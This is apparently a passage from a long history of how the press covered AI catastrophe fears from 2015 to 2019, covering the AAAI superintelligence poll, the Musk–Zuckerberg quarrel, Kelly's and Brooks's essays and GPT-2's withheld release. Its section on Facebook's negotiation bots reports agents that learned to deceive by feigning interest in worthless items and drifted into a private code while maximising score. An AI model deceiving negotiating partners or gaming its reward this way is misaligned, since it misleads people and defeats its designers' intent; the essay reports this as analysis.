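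Selman's reason was that some problems get harder very quickly as they grow. Checking every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices takes 2^*n* steps, so each extra choice doubles the work. A computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more choices in the same time, because 2^20 is roughly a million. Selman thought that people who expected more computing power to set off an intelligence explosion had overlooked this kind of limit. His objection is serious, but it applies most directly to exact solutions. A program that needs only good answers can ignore most of the combinations, as a Go program did the next year.

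Selman also told the magazine that AI systems often receive high-level goals, and that it was reasonable to study how to keep them from reaching those goals in dramatically unexpected ways. This concern is a milder form of Bostrom's perverse instantiation, though the writer presented it as an alternative to Bostrom's worry. When Musk announced his $10 million gift later that week, the writer added an update conceding that the article had "underplayed" FLI's interest in superintelligence.

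In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander answered these articles in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He complained that they quoted only the same few sceptics, chiefly Ng and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. He listed ten living researchers who had expressed concern or predicted superhuman machines, including Stuart Russell; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Alexander chose the names for their opinions, so the list cannot show how common those opinions were, but it is enough to show that "real AI researchers aren't worried" was false as a general statement.

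Alexander also found the sceptics less sceptical after reading more of their statements. LeCun thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, but added that "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. Alexander concluded that both sides wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic, and that they differed mainly over when to prepare. His summary understates the disagreement, because Brooks had called worrying about evil AI "an immense waste of time", and Ng would not sit on the committee.

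In the comments, a reader argued that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to enter the field, just as optimists about life on Mars are more likely to study Mars. Alexander replied that anyone who dismisses insiders as biased and outsiders as ignorant has "ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader answered that both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons. Both points are sound, which is a reason to judge the arguments themselves, and few of the articles did so at any length.

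### The Luddite award

The argument about funding was about the warnings' effects, so it could hold even if the warnings were correct. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio worried that claims of extreme danger would confuse the public and might put off investors and students. He also feared that people who believed the claims could target researchers. The magazine's writer concluded that the field's most urgent task was a "branding challenge".

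The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, took this furthest. Each year it gave a Luddite Award, named after the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century, for what it considered the worst opposition to technology. In December 2015 it named ten nominees and invited the public to vote (ITIF 2015). "Alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" won the following month, ahead of campaigners against genetically modified food and states that had banned red-light cameras. ITIF (2016) reported that the winners received 27 percent of the vote.

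ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that doomsday scenarios scare politicians and the public, which was "likely to erode support" for research and adoption. He named no investor or agency that had cut its spending. He also conceded that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk, which complicates his argument. Musk had already given FLI $10 million because he feared what AI might do, and in December 2015 he helped found OpenAI, then a nonprofit research organisation.

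AI had lost funding before. LeCun wrote in 2013 that hype had killed the field four times in five decades, but he meant the disappointment that follows exaggerated promises. Exaggerated fears had no comparable history. Ng instead complained in his Quora answer that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom", though he did not say which resources. *Kids Don't Try This at Home Robot Destroys Mankind* (2016), a post on the electronics hobbyist site Hackaday, suggested that money was a motive for the warnings. Its writer could understand the desire to write papers about killer AI, "especially when [Elon Musk] is sending you grant money".

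Some technology writers ridiculed ITIF's Luddite Award. In *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, written for the site Inverse, Blum contrasted the label with Musk's electric cars and his plans to settle Mars. Blum also linked the nomination to a July 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, merging two worries that ITIF had kept apart by nominating campaigners against "killer robots" separately. Patel's response in *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual Luddite Award* was "Wait, what?". *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, published by ACM Ubiquity on an Association for Computing Machinery blog, called the exercise "dumb" and recalled that the previous year's main winners were state governments that had stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. ITIF had thus defended Musk's company one year and criticised him the next, although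 Atkinson said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Se-dol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Until a few months earlier, most researchers had expected such a win to be about a decade away. AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through possible sequences of play. Go has more of these sequences than the universe has atoms, so AlphaGo used neural networks, trained on human games and millions of games against itself, to pick out the few worth searching.

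The match tested the claim of "no known path". In *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, an article for FLI, Conn (2016) quoted Russell as saying that the design contained nothing "radically new". Researchers had invented search trees, neural networks and learning from rewards decades before, and had assumed that Go would need another idea. Russell said the result suggested that "the techniques may be more powerful than we thought". Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, went further and concluded that general AI might need fewer breakthroughs than people believed. Brooks could fairly have replied that a board game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and that AlphaGo had no more understanding of people than a Roomba. But the win was evidence against one step in his reasoning, that large advances must wait for deep new ideas.

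TechRadar apparently changed its stance. In 2012 the site had covered the Cambridge centre with subheadings from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In 2016 it published *Why DeepMind's triumph over humanity should both excite and terrify you*, with "immortality or extinction, probably this century" in the line under the headline. The writer stated in TechRadar's own voice that once human-level AI exists there is "essentially no chance of halting development", that it would almost certainly begin improving itself, and that it would soon outpace people. The reporting was weak in places. The writer named Hawking and Musk as examples of "the people who know the most" about general AI, a description that Brooks had disputed, and called a program with no body "the very robots" that had defeated humanity.

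The Next Web (TNW), which had covered the Cambridge centre half-jokingly in 2012, changed its tone less. Its 2016 article *AlphaGo's victory means the world is about to change* quoted Russell on the work needed to keep AI under human control. It also quoted Sutton, who didn't think people should be scared but thought they "should be paying attention". The writer agreed with Sutton and asked readers to pay closer attention to "the rise of the machines".

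Wired's headline on Musk's gift had been about AI "turning evil", but the magazine now called worries about machines that break free of human control healthy "on some level". Guess quoted the passage on the data-management site Dataversity, along with the next lines, in which Wired's writer proposed getting beyond the idea of human versus machine. The Verge took little interest in danger and ran an interview, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, with a subheading about healthcare, robots and phones.

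These differences make it hard to attribute any general shift to AlphaGo. The change at each outlet appears in one or two articles, perhaps by different writers, and general news organisations were at least as ready to print a warning. *Rise of the Machines* (Le Roux, 2016), a wire story issued after Lee's third defeat, led with experts who said the win showed the need to keep AI under human control. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* drew the opposite lesson. It compared Go with diving, where machines take people far deeper than they can go alone, and with memorising the digits of pi, where computers passed people long ago without anyone expecting the apocalypse. Ng repeated his Mars line during the match, and Hackaday's mockery came out less than three months after the match.

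Even FLI did not use the result to raise the alarm. Conn reported a British survey in which 36 percent of people feared that AI would destroy humanity, but told readers that researchers did not expect AlphaGo to lead to anything like that soon.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In the month of the AlphaGo match, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 193 of its fellows, researchers elected for long and significant contributions to the field. It sent the one-question survey on behalf of Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, gives the wording in its summary, *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The question began with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every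 field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows, 41 percent of those surveyed, answered anonymously.

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

MIT Technology Review published the result on 20 September 2016 in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (Etzioni, 2016). The article opened with alarming headlines from The Guardian and Newsweek and traced many such headlines to Bostrom's influence. Etzioni added up the last two rows, which total 92.5 percent, and argued that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also had other grounds for thinking AI was limited. Inverse reported that his institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could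 pass the multiple-choice part of a New York science exam for eighth-graders (about age 13). Some 8,000 teams entered, and none scored above 60 percent.

At the start of November, the same magazine published a reply by Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, titled *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered Etzioni's survey himself. He had chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the experts who saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that the survey had asked the fellows about timing, while the headline was about danger. Bostrom had asked about danger in his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" for humanity.

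Dafoe and Russell also argued that Etzioni had attacked a claim Bostrom never made. Bostrom wrote that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close, and he thought the experts' typical dates were too early. They noted that 75 percent of the fellows polled expected superintelligence at some point, so Etzioni's editors could "just as easily" have run a headline saying that most experts thought it inevitable. They compared his reasoning with ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. As a warning about confident scientists, they pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

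The reply had weak points too. The 15 percent figure combines merely bad outcomes with extinction, so it doesn't measure fear of catastrophe. "Inevitable" is stronger than anything the fellows said. Rutherford's mistake is a striking example, but forecasters have also promised technologies that never came. Etzioni's suspicion of Bostrom's data on dates was also partly justified. The largest group in Bostrom's survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller was 72 people from a conference on artificial general intelligence. They were more likely to respond than the other groups and typically expected human-level machines sooner.

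Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, because when researchers need to start depends on both when superintelligence will arrive and how long it will take to learn to control it. Suppose that superintelligence is 40 years away. If learning to control it will take 30 years, researchers have ten years before they must begin. If it will take 50, they are already ten years late. Etzioni asked only about the arrival date, and nobody knew how long control would take. His "More than 25 years" option also covered both 26 years and 500, with no way for respondents to say which they meant, so an expert who chose it could have been very worried or not worried at all.

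This does not prove that work had to start in 2016. Ng's objection still applies, since control might take less time to work out if researchers wait until they can see what kind of machine they are dealing with. Dafoe and Russell answered that some of the problem does not depend on the design. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had written in 1960 about the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective, and people had still not solved that problem.

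In the years after the exchange, AI advanced far beyond board games. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting protein structures, according to Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026).

Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, appears below the reply. He wrote that scientists should assess the risk with data, that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and that "time will tell" on the remaining differences. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not defend inferring "no threat" from "more than 25 years". By November 2019 MIT Technology Review had given his article a milder headline, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", though the poll had not asked the experts about a threat.

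## 2017 to 2018: the Musk and Zuckerberg quarrel, and the turn to present harms

On 15 July 2017 Musk brought his warning about AI to the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, where he answered questions from Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017), a same-day Fortune report, described him as "unusually subdued" and noted his call for swift government intervention.

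This time Musk argued for regulating AI before anything went wrong, because "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it'll be too late". Governors could judge that argument on its merits, which was hardly possible with his 2014 warning about a demon. He said so few people were alarmed because the danger seemed "so ethereal" that they wouldn't know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people".

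Some writers treated killer robots as the substance of Musk's warning. eTeknix reported that Musk had predicted killer robots roaming the streets, and that "too late" meant after they arrived. In TechRadar's *Elon Musk warns 'AI is a fundamental risk'*, London joked about the plot of *The Terminator*, then suggested that the time to act might already be close. SiliconANGLE (2017) called Musk "somewhat a harbinger of doom" but reported his case for early rules. The computing news site Neowin (2017) discussed the speech alongside work by DeepMind and Oxford researchers on interrupting a misbehaving AI without teaching it to resist. This was about as close as the trade coverage came to the control problem. Outside the trade press, Discover asked researchers for their views in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, whose writer thought such concerns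 "far from delusional".

### The barbecue and the tweet

On 23 July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, took questions on a live broadcast from his garden in Palo Alto. When a viewer raised Musk's fears, Zuckerberg replied that he didn't understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that doing so was in some ways "pretty irresponsible". eTeknix's *Musk: Zuckerberg Doesn't Get AI* printed more of the answer, including his claim that arguing against AI means arguing against "safer cars that aren't going to have accidents". The news digest Newser added his other example, better medical diagnosis. Two days later Musk tweeted that he had talked to Zuckerberg about the subject, and that "His understanding of the subject is limited."

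Musk's tweet got the headlines, and the coverage treated the quarrel as entertainment. BGR's *Elon Musk Throws Shade At Zuckerberg, Says Facebook Boss Doesn't Understand AI* called the exchange "pretty entertaining". The Next Web's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says Zuckerberg's understanding of AI is 'limited'* (2017) described Zuckerberg "chilling" in his backyard. The Verge opened with the joke that a war between AI and humanity might be far off but "the war between tech billionaire and tech billionaire is only just beginning", which an Armenian news site repeated in *Musk dismisses Zuckerberg's understanding of AI threat as "limited"* (2017). The business press was no more serious. Samuelson (2017) began with "Popcorn, please" in the Fortune story *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*.

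The two men had barely contradicted each other. Zuckerberg was defending software that does one job, such as steering a car or reading a scan. Musk, whose own company sold cars with automated steering, was worried about a machine that could do nearly every job better than people. Someone could consistently hold both views. They did disagree about whether early regulation would slow down useful software, since Zuckerberg also objected to "slowing down the process of building AI". To examine that disagreement, a reporter would have had to ask what rules Musk had in mind. Although most readers were by then more interested in the quarrel, Fortune (2017) did report in early August that Musk had added "a dose of pragmatism" and wanted governments to begin by studying the technology.

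Musk's retort gave readers no reason to believe him except his claim to know more than Zuckerberg. In 2015 his critics had used much the same argument against him, saying that AI researchers knew more than he did. Zuckerberg's next public move, if Fortune read it correctly, was also an appeal to credentials. He mentioned that a Facebook paper had won an award at a leading computer vision conference. The exchange invited readers to side with one man or the other. On Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of AI Is Limited* (2017), which quoted both men, a comment titled "Elon is right" earned four points and the label "Insightful".

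Quillette (2017), an online opinion magazine, considered how others would behave if they merely suspected that Google was close to a breakthrough that would give its owners global dominance. It said this question was also "often lost in sarcastic talk of killer robots". The danger does not depend on a machine disobeying people.

In February 2018 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker questioned on a Wired podcast whether Musk was serious. Musk answered on Twitter that Pinker had confused narrow AI, like a car's, with general AI, which would have far more computing power and "an open-ended utility function", meaning a goal with no natural stopping point. This distinction had been missing from the exchange with Zuckerberg and made the new quarrel a little more informative, though Musk confused matters by writing as if a general AI already existed. Morris (2018) called the tweet a "smackdown".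 The New York Times covered the disagreement at length that June in Metz (2018), but the headline was still *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

### The chatbots that invented a language

While Musk and Zuckerberg were trading remarks, a story spread that Facebook had shut down two chatbots in alarm. Fact-checkers at Snopes thought the timing was "probably not a coincidence", because Musk's speech had reminded people of Skynet.

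In the experiment, reported in *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) paid pairs of people to haggle by typed message over small sets of books, hats and balls. Each person had a private list of what the items were worth, ten points in all, and if the two reported different deals, both got nothing. The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations and trained a neural network to imitate them. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they had it practise against a copy of itself, using reinforcement learning to raise its score.

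The score measured points, not whether the bots used English. If both copies kept learning, they could drift into any code that each had learned to respond to. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of a bot that repeats "the" five times to ask for five of something. The published method avoids this by freezing one of the copies and adding training on the human conversations after every four rounds of practice.

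Facebook had disclosed all this on 14 June, when it wrote that the two agents "developed their own language for negotiating" if both kept learning. The announcement caused no panic. VentureBeat described the training method, and SiliconANGLE's *Facebook made an almost sneaky AI that negotiates better deals for itself* (2017) focused on the bargaining.

A month later the design magazine Fast Co. Design published an article on the private language, printing some of the bots' gibberish. The researchers had decided to require English because they wanted bots that could talk to people. Later coverage described that decision in stronger terms. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* reported that the researchers noticed the new language and "Then they stopped it." SlashGear followed with *Facebook's AIs Made Their Own Language, But Researchers Killed It*.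 By the end of July one site was reporting that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug, and the British tabloid The Sun was asking whether machines were taking over. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM explained that the researchers had reprogrammed the bots, which news outlets had misreported as a shutdown.

Technology sites quickly corrected the story that Facebook had panicked and shut down an AI program. On 31 July Gizmodo published McKay (2017), *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*, which blamed "a game of content telephone". The next day The Register published *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), which included the line "Skynet this ain't" and quoted Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, who considered the bots no more sentient than "a bowl of noodles, or your shoes". Mike Lewis told Snopes that if changing an experiment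 counts as shutting down AI, then every researcher does so whenever they stop a job on a machine. eWEEK reported Facebook's explanation but kept the word "shutdown" in its headline, *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*.

The corrections also contained errors. Gizmodo repeated Fast Co. Design's claim that the system was a "generative adversarial network", a different technique in which one network makes forgeries and another tries to spot them. The Register attributed the gibberish to a software bug. By Lewis's account, nothing had malfunctioned; the researchers had rewarded the system for making deals and had forgotten to reward it for using English.

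The Register also blamed the laboratories for the hype, and Lipton complained that their blogs imitate journalism without criticizing their owners. Facebook's June announcement supports his complaint. In it, the company described chatbots that "build mental models of their interlocutors" and reported that its best agent matched human negotiators. In the paper, that agent scored slightly more than the people it faced, 4.6 points to 4.2, but 43 percent of those conversations ended with no deal.

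Neither Gizmodo nor The Register mentioned the finding that anyone worried about catastrophe should have noticed. The agents sometimes pretended to want a worthless item so that they could later "compromise" by conceding it, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. Both the trick and the code arose because a system trained to maximise a score found ways of doing so that its makers hadn't thought of. This was harmless with hats and balls at stake and researchers who could stop the experiment whenever they liked, but it is a small example of perverse instantiation. Lewis meant to reassure Snopes when he said that AI systems are "always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them", but Bostrom's argument starts from the same premise.

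The rumour persisted after it was corrected. *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (Sorokopud, 2021) was still debunking it four years later, and *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) brought it up again when people became alarmed by AI agents on a social network.

### Kelly's five heresies

Kevin Kelly, Wired's founding executive editor, had already made a better-argued case against these fears than the summer's jokes did. On 25 April he published a long essay on the "myth" of superhuman AI in Backchannel, an online magazine allied with Wired. Kelly (2017) counted Hawking, Musk and Gates among the smartest people alive but thought they had persuaded themselves of something closer to religion than science.

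Kelly's main argument is that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by cleverness, and a squirrel remembers the location of thousands of acorns, which no person could. Because minds are bundles of different abilities, Kelly called "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". He also held that no mind is truly general, because an engineer who improves one ability weakens another, and that a mind in silicon will think differently from one in living tissue.

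Kelly then disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that every physical quantity has a limit, so intelligence presumably has one too, and he could find no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially. When he asked Kurzweil for some, Kurzweil replied that each new level takes exponentially more effort and that the levels arrive at a steady rate, which Kelly considered nearly the opposite of an explosion. Kelly also argued that thinking isn't enough to make discoveries, since cells grow at their own pace and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He called the belief that it is enough "thinkism".

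The best reply was *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. It pointed out that all five of Kelly's heresies could be true and superintelligence could still arrive, since a machine "only needs to outperform us". Center field in baseball takes running, throwing and hitting, yet every major-league center fielder is better than the blogger at all of them. When minds have many abilities, some pairs can't be ranked, but a mind that is better at every ability clearly ranks higher. The blogger expected machines to overtake people gradually, one ability after another. A commenter objected that everyone knows what skills center field requires, but nobody has such a list for intelligence. That is true, but without a list Kelly can't be sure that people will stay ahead in some ability either.

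The "thinkism" argument holds up better, as a good reason to doubt that a machine could go from clever to vastly superhuman in a few days. It is less persuasive against a machine that takes thirty years, or one that does its damage with knowledge people already have. The argument about trade-offs has held up worst, because within a few years single language models could translate, write essays and program.

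Kelly conceded a good deal at the end of his essay. He put the probability of a superhuman AI at "greater than zero", agreed with OpenAI's aim of giving machines human values, and compared the risk to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but shouldn't govern city planning. Etzioni's critics could have agreed with most of this. Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly* (2017) shared the essay under a title that left out these concessions and called "superhuman" AI "bullshit".

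### Brooks and the argument from magic

Brooks returned to the subject that autumn in "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions", an essay MIT Technology Review published on 6 October. The subtitle was about mistakes that "distract us from thinking more productively about the future". He had already published a longer version on his own site.

In the longer version, Brooks (2017) imagined showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it glow, play music and display his own *Principia*, but he would have no way to guess that it needs recharging. Brooks's point was that we can't see the limits of a technology far enough beyond what we know. He complained that people kept telling him he didn't understand how powerful future AI would be, and he called this "a faith-based argument" because nobody can refute it. The criticism fairly describes a lot of writing about the singularity. But if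 the properties of such a machine are "completely unknown", as he wrote, nobody can promise that it will be safe either.

Brooks also criticized the standard example of a machine with the wrong goal, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. He thought it absurd that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society and still not understand that it was causing people problems. Bostrom's electrode example had already met this objection in 2014, since the machine in it knows that nobody wants the result. Brooks would need to show that understanding people makes a machine care about them, and his comparison with horses doesn't show that. People lived with these strong, independent animals for thousands of years, he noted, without proving a single theorem about them, but people were the ones in control.

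As evidence of how far AI still had to go, he wrote that no program of 2017 could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That was true at the time, but language models changed it within a few years. He also endorsed the adage that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and thought the second half probably applied to AI. He was therefore disputing the timing, an objection that Rahtz (2017), in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, had already answered that summer. Rahtz cited advisers to the US Department of Defense who had dismissed existential threats because they saw no sign of a breakthrough in general AI. He replied, much as Dafoe and Russell had to Etzioni, that the worry never depended on an early breakthrough.

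On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates, which made him easier to check than most people in this argument. His site has a scorecard for the predictions from as late as January 2026.

### A different subject for critics

Brooks dismissed both the fear of extinction and the fear of unemployment in his Technology Review essay, which made it awkward for anyone who wanted to replace the first fear with the second. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quoted the passage that lists mass job losses and a murderous AI among "things that are not going to happen".

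Job losses were nevertheless the concern usually offered in place of catastrophe that July. On the day of Musk's tweet, Ng, who had left Baidu, told a Harvard Business Review event that society was "over-investing our attention on evil AI" at the expense of attention to job losses. VentureBeat's editor-in-chief, Zerega, called him "a voice of reason" and wrote that the "asteroid bearing down on us" was the tens of thousands of workers whom AI would put out of a job. Zerega was openly using the present harm as a reason to drop the distant one. The asteroid comparison is odd, since tens of thousands of lost jobs, however painful, is a small harm beside the death of everyone. Rahtz had meant to write an essay naming unemployment as the most urgent problem but changed his mind as he read. He expected automation to come slowly and with plenty of notice, because getting a system from 99 percent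 reliable to 99.9999 percent takes most of the work.

Wired's response to Musk's speech to the governors focused on the problems of present-day AI in general. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* reproduces the headline and a passage from the article. In that passage Ryan Calo, a law professor who works on robotics policy, found it interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing people when "a person died in a car he built that was self-driving". The remark also counts against Zuckerberg, who had given safer cars as his example of what AI was good for.

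A Quartz contributor emphasized AI's benefits and wanted attention to shift to data scientists and to police who use facial recognition to find trafficking victims. Within a year, facial recognition had become a standard example of what was wrong with AI.

Researchers had been building the case for attention to present harms. The AI Now Initiative, founded by Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google, gave reporters new material each year. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) covered automation, inequality, biased systems and the field's own lack of diversity. At that year's symposium, Crawford and Whittaker used events from the previous twelve months to show how fast AI was entering core institutions (*AI Now 2017 Symposium*, 2017). By 2018 the organisation was a university research centre, with rights and liberties among its four areas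 of work (AI Now, 2018).

A run of stories with hard evidence followed. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. In March Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven analyse drone video. Thousands of Google employees protested, and by June the company had decided not to renew the contract. In July the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, which matched 28 of them to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that the group had set the confidence threshold too low for police work.

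A reporter writing about a contract or an error rate doesn't need to mention superintelligence or first win an argument about the year 2060. The explicit claim that present harms were a reason to set aside fears of catastrophe came mainly from commentary such as Zerega's and headlines such as Wired's. In a milder correction of the chatbot story, McKay also discussed software that predicts riots and might help police justify crackdowns, and wrote that "so far" the risks lay mainly in how people used such power. McKay left open a later robot revolt with the phrase "At least not yet."

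The case for the redirection depends on the untested claim that attention to one danger takes attention from the other. A biased face recognition system is no evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Calo's point about the car is a good one about Musk but doesn't address Bostrom's argument. In favor of the redirection, reporters could interview victims of the harms of 2018, and companies changed course when a story ran. Rahtz worried instead that, after three years of Terminator pictures, research on long-term risk had come to look like "something of a silly thing to work on". He thought this would put off recruits to a field already short of them and could turn other AI researchers against it.

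## 2019 to October 2022: GPT-2, GPT-3 and the claim that a chatbot was sentient

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write a plausible news story from one opening sentence, but declined to publish the full version. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major laboratory was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons. The warning came from the people who had built the system, rather than from a famous physicist or a car maker, and it concerned spam and fake news.

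### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had voted for. Given an opening, it can write an article by adding one predicted word after another. In the best-known sample, the opening described scientists who had found English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 added a biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, to investigate them. OpenAI's announcement of the system, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that about half of GPT-2's attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

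OpenAI published a technical paper, some code and a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It listed four uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous" or the words "extinction" or "superintelligence".

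All four uses require a person who wants to do harm. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, contrasts this "malicious use" with Bostrom and Russell's scenario, in which an AI system causes a catastrophe that its makers never intended. A spammer who uses GPT-2 still controls it, and better spam filters would help against him. They would do nothing about Bostrom's problem, which would remain even if everyone with access to the system meant well.

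Inside OpenAI, however, the two worries were connected. A senior staff member told Shevlane that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing", because AI was advancing quickly and researchers needed practice in holding things back before doing so became very important. The staff member also recalled reading a Google post about generating long, realistic articles and deciding that OpenAI should speak first and "try and frame this".

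In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish his copy unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, talked to him about Russian disinformation, but he still meant to publish. Then a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making superintelligence safe, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. The researcher argued that a habit of caution mattered more, because laboratories would need it when they built far more powerful systems. Leahy immediately changed his mind. Someone who had read only about fake news would not have known about this argument.

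### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, so their stories came out together. It had also let several of them try the full model. *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (Vincent, 2019), a long report for The Verge, explained how the system worked and how propagandists might use it. Vincent gave the model an antisemitic prompt, and it responded with more antisemitism. The article does not discuss extinction.

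Other editors also put the misuse in the title, as in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Datanami's *The AI That Writes Fake News* (2019) and TechCentral.ie's *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of 'malicious applications'* (2019). BetaNews' *Fake news* also suggested that the system "may be too dangerous to be released". Robitzki's Futurism story led with an "amazing new AI".

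The remaining headlines left out what the danger was. They included Wired's *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public*, TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* and Gizmodo's, in which a company backed by Musk claimed to have built a text generator "Too Dangerous to Release". Slashdot took its headline, *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* (2019), from The Guardian, whose version added "say creators". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's new language bot is scary good at predicting text* (2019), ended with "perhaps too good".

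The table counts a headline only if it mentions or alludes to loss of control, mass death or extinction, so a headline about fake news falls under none of the five stances on catastrophe.

| Outlet and key words | Danger in the headline | Stance on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent, "Slanders" | Misuse | None |
| MIT Technology Review, "mass-producing fake news" | Misuse | None |
| Datanami, "Writes Fake News" | Misuse | None |
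| TechCentral.ie, "malicious applications" | Misuse | None |
| BetaNews, "Fake news", "too dangerous" | Misuse | None |
| Robitzki, "Amazing" | None | None |
| The Next Web, "scary good" | Unspecified | None |
| Wired, "Too Dangerous to Make Public" | Unspecified | None; relay under a looser rule |
| TechRadar, "too dangerous to release" | Unspecified | None; relay under a looser rule |
| Gizmodo, "Too Dangerous to Release" | Unspecified | None; relay under a looser rule |
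| Slashdot, "May Be Too Dangerous" | Unspecified | None; relay under a looser rule |

Under the strict rule, none of the 11 headlines expresses a stance on catastrophe. If "too dangerous" is enough, four relay a warning of catastrophe. Counting headlines that contain words like "dangerous" will therefore show a burst of alarm about AI in February 2019 that is mostly absent from the articles. The one clear allusion to catastrophe was a joke in the general press, in a Guardian column that told readers to brace for "the robot apocalypse".

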